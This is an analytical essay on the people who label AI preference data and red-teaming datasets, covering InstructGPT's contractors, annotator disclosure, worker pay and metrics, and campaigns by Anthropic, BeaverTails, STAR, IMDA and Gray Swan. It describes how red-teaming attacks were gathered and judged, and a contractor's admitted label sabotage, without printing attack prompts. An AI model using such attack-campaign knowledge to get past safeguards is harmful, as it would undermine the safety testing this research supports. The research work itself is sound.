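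Nineteen contractors, about half of the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about their background. Fourteen were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. The answers only partly match Ouyang and colleagues' description of the team as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ten people identified as Southeast Asian, but the published percentages for nationality imply four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Each person accounts for more than five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't reply may have been quite different.

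### The rules the contractors followed

Ouyang and colleagues changed their labelling instructions during the project and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Contractors had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers explain that the evaluation measured what they really cared about, whereas using the same order in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request.

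Suppose a user asks for an advertisement claiming that antibiotics cure colds. Under the training rules, a contractor should prefer a lively advertisement to a reply that corrects the claim, but under the evaluation rules the same contractor should usually prefer the correction. Anyone who compared the two labels without knowing that the rules had changed would conclude that the contractor was inconsistent.

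The evaluation rules also had an exception that let contractors prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or lending. They had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant. In borderline cases, contractors were supposed to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The instructions were mostly prescriptive, but they relied on this descriptive question in the cases where annotators were most likely to disagree.

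Labelling instructions can also lead to flaws in a model even when annotators follow them well. OpenAI told its contractors to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Contractors rated toxicity on a scale from 0 to 2, using separate instructions that defined toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. A score of 0 meant not at all toxic, 1 meant either that the text was slightly toxic or that some people could consider it toxic, and 2 meant unambiguously toxic. The middle score therefore covers both a mild insult that everybody recognises and a remark that half of readers find vile and the rest find harmless. An average of these scores mixes how toxic the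 text is with how much people disagree about it.

The same instructions contain an apparent leftover from an earlier version. Contractors are supposed to rate how plausibly an output continues the prompt on a scale from 1 (worst) to 7, but the instructions later give 2 as the score for a plausible output. Even so, all 19 people who answered a survey about the work agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. People can feel sure of what a rule means and still interpret it differently, so these answers are weak evidence that they applied the instructions in the same way.

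OpenAI dropped the "potentially harmful" question because it required too much speculation. Contractors could not see what product an output might end up in, because the prompts came from the Playground, a page where customers tried out models. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a toxic sentence could do harm in a public chatbot but be useful for training a toxicity detector. Their narrower questions covered sexual content, violent content and text that denigrated a protected class, but contractors found these so rarely that the researchers could not detect significant differences between models.

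### Agreement with and without screening

OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data. These contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened team, even though the screened team's members had all matched the researchers' judgements fairly well.

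The gap is larger than the margins of error, although these may be too narrow if they were calculated without accounting for each person's labelling habits. But the gap doesn't show that screening made the labels worse. OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report that both groups compared the same outputs. If the unscreened group saw pairs with a more obvious winner, its members would have agreed with each other more often for that reason alone.

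Screening could have improved the labels while lowering agreement, since two contractors who both miss a coded slur count as agreeing. To learn whether screening helped, OpenAI would have had to give both groups the same outputs and compare their labels with reference labels that neither group had helped to make. The published figures don't show whether screening improved the labels, and they provide no evidence that it made annotators more consistent.

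Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether preference models had learned the tastes of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the others. Guessing would get 50% right, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new contractors.

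Most of what the models learned therefore applied to the rest of the team. The test is much weaker evidence about the public, because all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. The unscreened contractors provide slightly broader evidence, since they preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did. Labellers could still have disagreed often about single outputs, because a large difference between two models remains visible after many errors and differences of taste average out.

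Such averaging does not help with any single training example. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison. Contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into 6 to 36 pairs. If a contractor misunderstood the prompt, every pair from that ranking could be wrong. The pairs were so closely related that the preference model overfitted when the researchers trained it on them as separate examples.

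### What developers disclose now

Developers have never followed a common standard for reporting on annotators. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, looked for answers to ten questions in the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One question was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had documented this in detail, and they did so in their early papers.

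Those early accounts differed in what they covered. In a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising text, Stiennon and colleagues found that even the project's own researchers agreed with one another on only 73% (±4 points) of comparisons. OpenAI later released about 179,000 comparisons from that project and 16,900 from WebGPT, a 2021 system that wrote long answers to questions, but it has not released InstructGPT's labels. Anthropic published its data and excerpts from its instructions for an early assistant, but largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

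Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". They also recorded whether each reply was safe. Meta described a series of tests on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and its own guidelines, but Chalkidis notes that these tests were for people who wrote example replies. It is unclear whether the annotators who compared replies also took them. Meta did not report how many annotators there were or their backgrounds.

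Chalkidis found no further information about hiring or selection in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, and none at all for Gemma and Qwen. For Gemini, Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference labels.

The survey is one person's reading of many long documents, and it has mistakes. Fifty-three percent of InstructGPT's contractors gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but Chalkidis reports that they were based in Southeast Asia. He also finds it unclear how OpenAI obtained preference data from its customers, but the customers supplied prompts and the contractors ranked the outputs. Neither mistake affects the main finding, which other evidence supports.

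Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and has two sentences on crowdworkers. Anthropic writes that workers on outside platforms choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack its models, and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. The section doesn't report the number of workers, the selection criteria or the agreement rates. Its wording is nearly the same as in the 2025 card for Claude 4. The earlier card said that Anthropic's wellness standards for crowdworkers were in a services agreement on its website, while the newer one refers to "our procurement contracts".

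Researchers at Stanford University score developers' disclosures every year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies and lists training data among the subjects they are most opaque about. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives OpenAI 0 for its o3 model on both the instructions it gives annotators and their working conditions. OpenAI submitted that report itself, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so outsiders' failure to find the information does not fully explain the missing answers.

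Anthropic also scored 0 on both points for Claude 4, and on the sources of its human-made data. It told the Stanford team that this data came from its own staff and several vendors, and that it withheld further details to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. A company can score 0 even if it has disclosed something. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* explains that Anthropic had published considerable information about protections for workers but none about their pay, and that the index gives no partial credit. The team also did not count the instructions in Anthropic's early papers, because nobody outside the company could tell whether it still used them.

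Disclosure has declined most at Meta and OpenAI. Among the six companies in every edition of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

Chalkidis considers trade secrecy a possible reason for the shorter accounts of labelling but gives more weight to other explanations: technical reports now concentrate on new abilities, the methods of collecting labels may have changed little, and developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. If human labels matter less than they did, a shorter account of them is easier to defend. But readers can't judge whether they matter less, because recent documents seldom state what share of the feedback came from people.

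### Workers on metrics, time and pay

Journalists and unions have supplied some of the missing detail. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023) that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, provides more recent evidence from the United States. It presents a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them, carried out between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and TechEquity is a campaign group.

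Workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Only 14% thought their employer had made the metrics for remaining in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A worker at the vendor GlobalLogic described a 97% accuracy target and guidance that did not cover the range of AI responses to be rated. Another, who had worked for the platform Outlier, said the company treated subjective projects as objective and that a reviewer without relevant expertise had marked down work in the worker's own field.

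Accuracy targets of this kind can distort labels when the task asks for an opinion. If workers keep their jobs by matching a reviewer's answers, their safest strategy is to predict what the reviewer will choose. The resulting labels may agree closely with one another but reveal little about what the workers think.

Many workers also had too little time. Employers gave 69% of respondents an average time for each type of task, and more than half of this group felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long, with no pay for any extra time. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of time limits. If these tasks are mostly the long and difficult ones, the remaining labels will show higher agreement than the full set would have.

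In an interview, a former Outlier worker described red-teaming work that allowed two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if the attempt failed. These terms give workers a financial reason to count a borderline reply as a success. The interview does not show that anyone did so, but a developer who uses attackers' own verdicts needs to know how it paid them.

Of those surveyed, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they were not adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity give a figure of 87% in their summary, but it includes people to whom this happened only about once a month. They also report that Google changed its rules for people rating Gemini in late 2024. Raters had previously skipped specialist answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but under the new policy they rated the parts they understood. OpenAI had generally told InstructGPT's contractors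 to skip such items. A rater who follows Google's newer rule may give a good mark to a well-written medical answer without noticing that the dose is wrong.

The contractors who answered OpenAI's survey in 2022 were much happier. Seventeen of the 19 thought their pay was fair and none thought it unfair. The two surveys cannot be compared directly, partly because OpenAI asked whether the task was clear, while the union asked about the standards for keeping a job. OpenAI's contractors may also have hesitated to criticise a client, even in an anonymous survey, and dissatisfied contractors may have left before it was sent. The union recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints are more likely to respond. Its sample included content writers and search result raters as well as people who label data for language models.

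The known size of OpenAI's team allows a rough check on how much the missing answers could matter. If all 21 or so contractors who did not respond had found the instructions unclear, nearly half of the team would still have found them clear. Nobody knows how many workers saw the invitation to the union's survey, so the same check is not possible there. The survey is good evidence that unclear metrics and unworkable time limits exist at several large vendors, but it cannot establish what share of annotators face them.

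### Contractors who use AI

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, gives the most detailed recent account of OpenAI's labelling. It describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. According to one guide, replies should be accurate, helpful, clear, natural and "appropriately warm".

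These contractors sometimes see a summary of what the user has previously done with ChatGPT, context that InstructGPT's contractors lacked. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal information. The company acknowledges that this filter can miss some personal information or remove too much. When it removes too much, a contractor may have to judge a reply without a relevant detail. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

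A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

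Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. This reply and the internal documents support the claim that contractors use AI and lose their jobs for it, but they don't show how common this is. Reviewers checking for AI use are not allowed to run detection software, which is described as unreliable in one document, so they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Nobody has published how often reviewers miss AI use or wrongly accuse someone, so even a full count of dismissals would not show how common AI use is.

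Wording and punctuation also can't reveal AI use when a contractor only clicks on the better of two replies. Most direct measurements of AI use have the same limitation because they concern writing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then looked for AI use with keystroke records and a text classifier. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and workers have less to gain from AI when a task takes one click, so the estimate should not be applied to preference labels. It does show that crowdworkers were already commonly using AI in 2023 on at least one kind of task.

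### Deliberate mislabelling and how it would show

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they paid no attention to the outputs and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. The article includes no documents supporting this account. It is believable because the contractor was admitting misconduct and had little obvious reason to invent it, but it is evidence of only one person's behaviour.

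Agreement statistics would register these kinds of misconduct very differently. Suppose honest contractors agree on 72.6% of comparisons between two outputs, and that 20% of labels then come from contractors who consult the same AI model. The model always gives the same answer, and it agrees with honest contractors as often as they agree with one another. For any comparison with two labels, both come from the model 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and those always match. The other 96% of pairs match at the usual rate:

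0.04 + 0.96 × 0.726 ≈ 0.737

The same method gives the results for random and deliberately bad choices:

| Source of 20% of the labels | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Honest contractors | 72.6% |
| The same AI model | 73.7% |
| Random choice | 64.5% |
| The output the contractor thinks is worse | 58.1% |

AI use slightly raises agreement between labellers, by less than the margin of error that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's contractors. Random choices and sabotage lower it noticeably. None of these changes would be visible in data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had a single label. A vendor can also catch random choices and sabotage by mixing in test items with known answers, as long as the contractor does not recognise them. A contractor who consults a good AI model would probably pass these tests.

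The saboteur is probably right that one person has little effect on a large dataset. If 80% of honest contractors prefer one reply and 1% of all labels are deliberately reversed, the share of labels favouring that reply falls to 79.4%. Reversed labels would do more damage on a subject that only a few contractors are qualified to judge, because one person could supply a large share of the labels.

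## How red-teaming datasets were collected, and by whom

In red-teaming, a few people often supply most of the attacks and many of the labels. The subjects they choose determine which harms a dataset covers, and in some campaigns they also decide which attacks count as successes. Anthropic documented its 2022 campaign in unusual detail, and later projects have reused its attacks.

### Anthropic's 324 attackers

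Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. They asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a few example topics, but let them choose any topic. Workers wrote a short description of their plan and then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking.

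Attackers worked without a set definition of "harmful". They reported success in about 35% of cases, and their ratings clustered at both ends of the scale.

About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Mechanical Turk workers had an incentive to work quickly because they received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long it took. Upwork contractors earned $20 an hour. Some crowdworkers reused the same sentence many times and changed only a word or two. These near-duplicates increase the number of attacks but add little information, and a classifier trained on some of them and tested on the rest is likely to seem more accurate than it is.

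Only 115 of the 324 attackers answered a survey about their background. Of these, 82% were white, 64% had a degree and nobody was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not link respondents' backgrounds to their attacks, and it is unclear how many of the 50 most active attackers answered.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific or unusually skilled attackers had produced their main results, the differences between types and sizes of model. The differences held up in a statistical model that estimated a separate baseline for each attacker and adjusted for the platform and for how harmful the attacker's plan sounded. This is good evidence that the comparisons between models do not depend on a few people's skill. It does not show how well the attacks covered the possible topics, because adjusting for an attacker's success rate cannot add topics that person never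 tried.

One of the main results also depends on whether the preference model or the attackers judge harmlessness. Anthropic's preference model gave better harmlessness scores to larger models trained with human feedback, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained those models to score well with the same preference model, so some of the improvement may reflect the training target. Attackers may also have lowered their standards when a model was hard to provoke, counting a milder reply as a success. Without a shared definition of harm, the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

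### What happened when other people judged the attacks

The 1,000 attacks that Anthropic sent for review were split equally between two of its largest models. Fleiss's kappa for the attacker and three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's ratings.

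Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the ratings, so a 3 and a 4 count as a disagreement just as a 0 and a 4 do. Merging the ratings removes many disagreements about degree and keeps those about whether the attack worked, which explains part of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49.

The other two figures give a rough estimate of how well attackers agreed with reviewers. Four people form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If chance agreement is similar for all six, the overall kappa is the average of the kappa between reviewers and the kappa *x* between attackers and reviewers:

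(0.55 + *x*) / 2 = 0.49

*x* = 0.43

Attackers therefore agreed with reviewers less than reviewers agreed with one another. This may be partly because attackers had a stake in the result. It may also be because the reviewers, who all came from Upwork, shared a chat channel where they could exchange examples and question the researchers, and people who discuss cases tend to develop a common standard. Kappa doesn't show the direction of a disagreement, so these figures are not evidence that attackers judged their own attacks too generously.

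Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it, which protected them from distressing material. This could also affect the labels if the people most troubled by a subject tend to skip it, leaving the ratings to people who mind it less.

### The attacks that nobody made

Reviewers also tagged each attack with up to two of 20 topics. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying were the most common. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were much rarer. Ganguli and colleagues had encouraged attackers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This was a reasonable safeguard, but it probably helps explain why the dataset has less on some of the gravest harms.

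The dataset also had gaps unrelated to distress. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' data. A low attack success rate in the dataset is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the attackers may have missed its weaknesses.

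Some crowdworkers asked about weapons or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these workers could judge the answers. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers mark attacks that only an expert could evaluate. Outside researchers have since audited labels from Anthropic's data.

### Twenty workers and a test of writing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's red-teaming training data, about 44,000 comparisons between pairs of replies, and a larger helpfulness dataset. When the researchers first assessed their workers, roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers had supplied about 80% of the data.

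The researchers assessed these prolific workers mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and kept working with a select group. They expected good writers to be good judges too, and writing was easier to check than labels. OpenAI did almost the reverse, testing candidates on their agreement with its own staff.

Bai and colleagues later found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. With two options chosen about equally often, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. The agreement rate was well below the 72.6% among OpenAI's screened contractors, even though Anthropic had removed comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. That should have eliminated many close calls.

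The check used about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least five percentage points. It also mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so it doesn't show how often people agreed on red-teaming alone. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The project found no evidence that good writers are also good judges, but choosing workers by their writing was not necessarily a mistake, since the company had no comparison group chosen in another way.

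The largest preference model was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This may be because training on many labels averaged out mistakes that only some workers made.

In the red-teaming comparisons, each conversation continued from the reply that the worker had chosen as more harmful, so the data contain many judgements about which of two bad replies was worse and few examples of a good response to a hostile user. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue conversations from the better reply.

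### How BeaverTails relabelled the attacks

For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University took only the opening questions from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and added prompts from a Chinese safety dataset. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several new answers to each question, and hired new annotators to judge the answers. The larger version of the dataset has 16,851 questions, 99,734 question-and-answer pairs and 333,963 safety labels, or about 3.3 labels per pair.

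BeaverTails carried over none of Anthropic's success ratings, which described whole conversations with different models. An opening question may be innocent even if an attack followed. BeaverTails still reflects the attackers' choice of subjects, including any gaps and repetition that remained after selection.

The new labels followed much more prescriptive rules than Anthropic's. Annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the question and answer together, so a pair with a hostile question could still be labeled safe if the answer was good.

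The guidelines separated harm from truth. In one of their examples, an answer describes the events of January 6th as a Ukrainian presidential election, and annotators were to label it safe because the error had no bearing on safety, law or morality. However, a correct statistic about race could be unsafe if the model presented it carelessly.

AIJet Data, a labelling vendor, selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates. Each had to match at least 90% of the research team's answers on a test. The vendor then checked completed batches. The researchers inspected at least 10% of the items and accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels.

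Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of annotations in the first two weeks. Annotators had been judging safety and ranking the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about whether an incorrect answer could be harmless and how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers then split the work into two stages, so that annotators judged safety using the 14 categories before ranking the answers. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%, and over two months it went from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers credit much of the improvement to the new format, but the annotators were also gaining experience, and the vendor was discussing difficult cases with the researchers almost daily.

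Different annotators gave the same safety label 81.7% of the time. This is very close to what the 90% target would produce. If two annotators each match the researchers on 90% of items and depart from them independently, they agree with each other on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

The match may be a coincidence, but it fits a process that trained people to reproduce one team's judgements. Since 55% of the labels were "unsafe", the corresponding kappa is about 0.63, which is respectable for harm labels.

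Ranking was much less consistent, with annotators agreeing on which of two answers was more harmless only 60.9% of the time. The rules placed every safe answer above every unsafe one, so where two annotators worked from the same safety labels, they had to agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. They must therefore have agreed even less often on the remaining pairs.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. American crowdworkers chose many, perhaps most, of the subjects, and a team in China then judged the answers, so neither group represents the views of the general public.

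### STAR's generated instructions

Attackers who choose their own topics can drift towards familiar or easy ones. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested a more controlled method at Google DeepMind. Software generated instructions with up to five parameters:

- the safety rule that the attacker should try to make the model break;
- how adversarial the attacker should be;
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information;
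- a topic, which the attacker chose before starting;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

In January 2024, 225 attackers produced 8,360 dialogues, an average of 37 each, compared with 120 each in Anthropic's campaign. The team paid people for their time, so they did not earn more by rushing. Most attackers also worked as annotators, but nobody saw the same dialogue twice. All participants lived in the United States. About 55% identified as white and 24% as Black, and the team could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted.

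To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's attacks, a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that real users flagged for bad model behavior. They then grouped the conversations by meaning into 20 clusters. The shares below come from their published counts.

| Source | Largest cluster | Share in its three largest clusters | Share about advice and recommendations |
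|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias (25%) | 56% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts (21%) | 52% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training (18%) | 43% | 0.4% |
| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations (30%) | 55% | 30% |

STAR's attacks were about as concentrated on a few subjects as those in Anthropic's dataset, and more so than those in the DEF CON contest, but STAR's attackers concentrated on subjects the researchers had asked for, particularly racism and gender stereotypes. The counts are good evidence that generated instructions steer people towards chosen subjects. They do not support the abstract's stronger claim that STAR improved coverage of the risks.

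All three red-teaming datasets largely missed the most common subject of conversations users flagged. Users may have flagged many of those conversations for being unhelpful rather than harmful, and differences in writing style can also affect the clusters. Still, people who set out to attack a model evidently talk to it about different subjects than people who run into trouble by accident.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, because STAR also recruited its attackers differently. Those attackers targeted a different model and had longer conversations than Anthropic's did. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of a controlled experiment. Recruiting one pool of attackers and giving a random half of them open-ended instructions would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of recruitment.

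### Attackers and annotators from the targeted group

STAR normally assigned dialogues about a demographic group to annotators from that group, on the reasoning that members would recognise attacks on it more readily and had a stronger claim to judge them. It also collected labels from people outside the group to measure the effect of this matching.

Members said that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule more often than outsiders did, but the size of the overall gap is uncertain. The text of the paper gives 45% against 30%, while its tables give 45% against 39% or 38%. The tables also give results for each rule:

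| Rule | Annotators in the group | Annotators outside the group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

If outsiders flagged 41% of dialogues under each rule, their combined rate should also be about 41%. The overall gap is then about four percentage points, not 15. The effect for hate speech is larger and statistically significant, but a test that treats each person's labels as independent would overstate its certainty. Only 17% of the dialogues had labels from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between people who read different conversations.

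Members and outsiders also seemed to notice different things. In the dialogues the researchers read, members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Members' higher rate of flags does not show that they were more accurate, because there is no independent correct answer to compare their labels with. The argument for giving their labels priority is that the people a remark targets should have more say.

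Matching attackers to the group they targeted had no clear effect. Half of the attacks on each group came from its members. Members got the model to break some rule in 41% of attempts, compared with 35% for outsiders (p = 0.10). They got it to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders (p = 0.30). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. A six-point difference with p = 0.10 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +13 points, which includes differences larger than the one for matched annotators on hate speech.

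Matching also makes one of STAR's findings harder to interpret. Weidinger and colleagues report that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. But annotators normally judged dialogues about their own demographic group. If one group of annotators was stricter than the other, the rates would differ even if the model had treated both groups alike. Having one mixed panel judge a sample of all the dialogues would show how much of the gap comes from the annotators.

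### Arbitration of large disagreements

Two annotators rated each STAR dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their answers. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations and gave a separate rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

The explanations made many disagreements understandable. Annotators disagreed over whether a story depicting racist violence promoted hatred or merely described it, whether disclaimers excused a list of stereotypes, and whether bull riding counted as a dangerous activity. A policy team could use such cases to improve its rules. Arbitrators usually gave some weight to both annotators' arguments instead of choosing a side.

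But arbitration did not cover every disagreement. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one point apart, so two annotators could reach opposite verdicts without triggering it. These are likely to be the borderline cases where another opinion would help most. A project that reports a simple success rate would do better to arbitrate whenever the yes-or-no verdicts differ.

Alpha for STAR's labels was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts, close to the values from Anthropic's review. The tasks and statistics differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures are no evidence that experts, matched annotators and written reasons led to much higher agreement. Weidinger and colleagues say that arbitration improved reliability, citing the quality of the arbitrators' reasoning. To test the claim, they would have needed a second arbitrator for the same disputes,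 to see whether the verdict depended on who gave it.

### Public and multilingual exercises

Several recent campaigns have recruited beyond crowdwork platforms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three that involved the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, including the US pilot in which annotators gave higher risk scores than the red teamers did. The paper calls that pilot the first AI red-teaming event open to all residents of the organising institution's jurisdiction. Open entry widens the pool, but participants are still volunteers with the time and interest to take part.

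Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a more selective exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries, and 308 people from seven countries joined an online round. In workshops beforehand, the specialists helped decide what to test. Participants from each country named the biases that concerned them most, and those from India added caste to the organisers' list.

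Participants flagged replies that they considered biased, and trained annotators decided which to accept. The two rounds had almost the same acceptance rate:

| Round | Flagged replies | Accepted replies | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, 54 specialists | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Online, 308 participants | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

Annotators rejected about four in ten claimed successes, which is a good reason not to rely on attackers' own verdicts. The similar rates do not show that specialists and online volunteers were equally good judges, because the rounds covered different countries and languages, and the specialists may have flagged subtler cases that annotators found harder to accept.

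The scoring system also shaped the results. It rewarded participants for covering several kinds of bias, avoiding repetition and succeeding with a single message, partly because single messages are easier to reuse in automated tests. IMDA found that 86.1% of the in-person successes took one turn and concluded that bias was easy to elicit. That may well be true, but participants had a reason to stop after one turn, so the percentage can't show how often a longer conversation would have been necessary.

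Replies in regional languages made up 69.4% of the accepted in-person successes. This share depends partly on how many attempts people made in each language, so it is not a success rate. IMDA acknowledges that participants' fluency also influenced the share. The organisers wanted the threshold for harm to reflect each country's expectations, which makes the labels more meaningful locally but harder to compare between countries.

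National AI safety institutes faced the same difficulty in a joint test with a common set of prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute wrote a shared annotation guide and each participating institute labelled one to three languages. The institutes recorded whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and added a "not applicable" option after discussing cases that fitted neither answer. A shared guide helps, but if only one institute labels each language, a difference between two languages may come from the model or from how the institutes label. Having bilingual annotators label some replies in both languages would help separate these causes.

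Prize contests attract different people and produce far more attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a company that organised one with the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models in about a month, with $171,800 in prizes. The success rate was 3.4%, roughly a tenth of the rate that Anthropic's attackers reported. This gap doesn't show that models had become ten times safer, because contestants could retry repeatedly and each failure lowered the rate, whereas Anthropic counted a whole conversation as one attack.

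Organisers can avoid disputed labels by choosing a goal that software can verify. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from simulated apps. Participants succeeded if they obtained the right piece of text, so nobody had to decide whether a reply was harmful. The method suits tests for data leaks, but it cannot settle whether a joke about an ethnic group is offensive.

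### The people who build the datasets

The researchers who design red-teaming datasets are also a narrow group. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries. Twelve had built such a dataset and 10 had reused one. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and one was still at high school. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers in companies and universities, included at least five male university researchers aged 21 to 28.

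Alvarado Garcia and colleagues started from public datasets and invited the makers and users of the most popular ones first. Three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, compared with 19 of the other 60. Their results therefore describe academic work on public datasets much better than they describe the private testing companies do before releasing a model.

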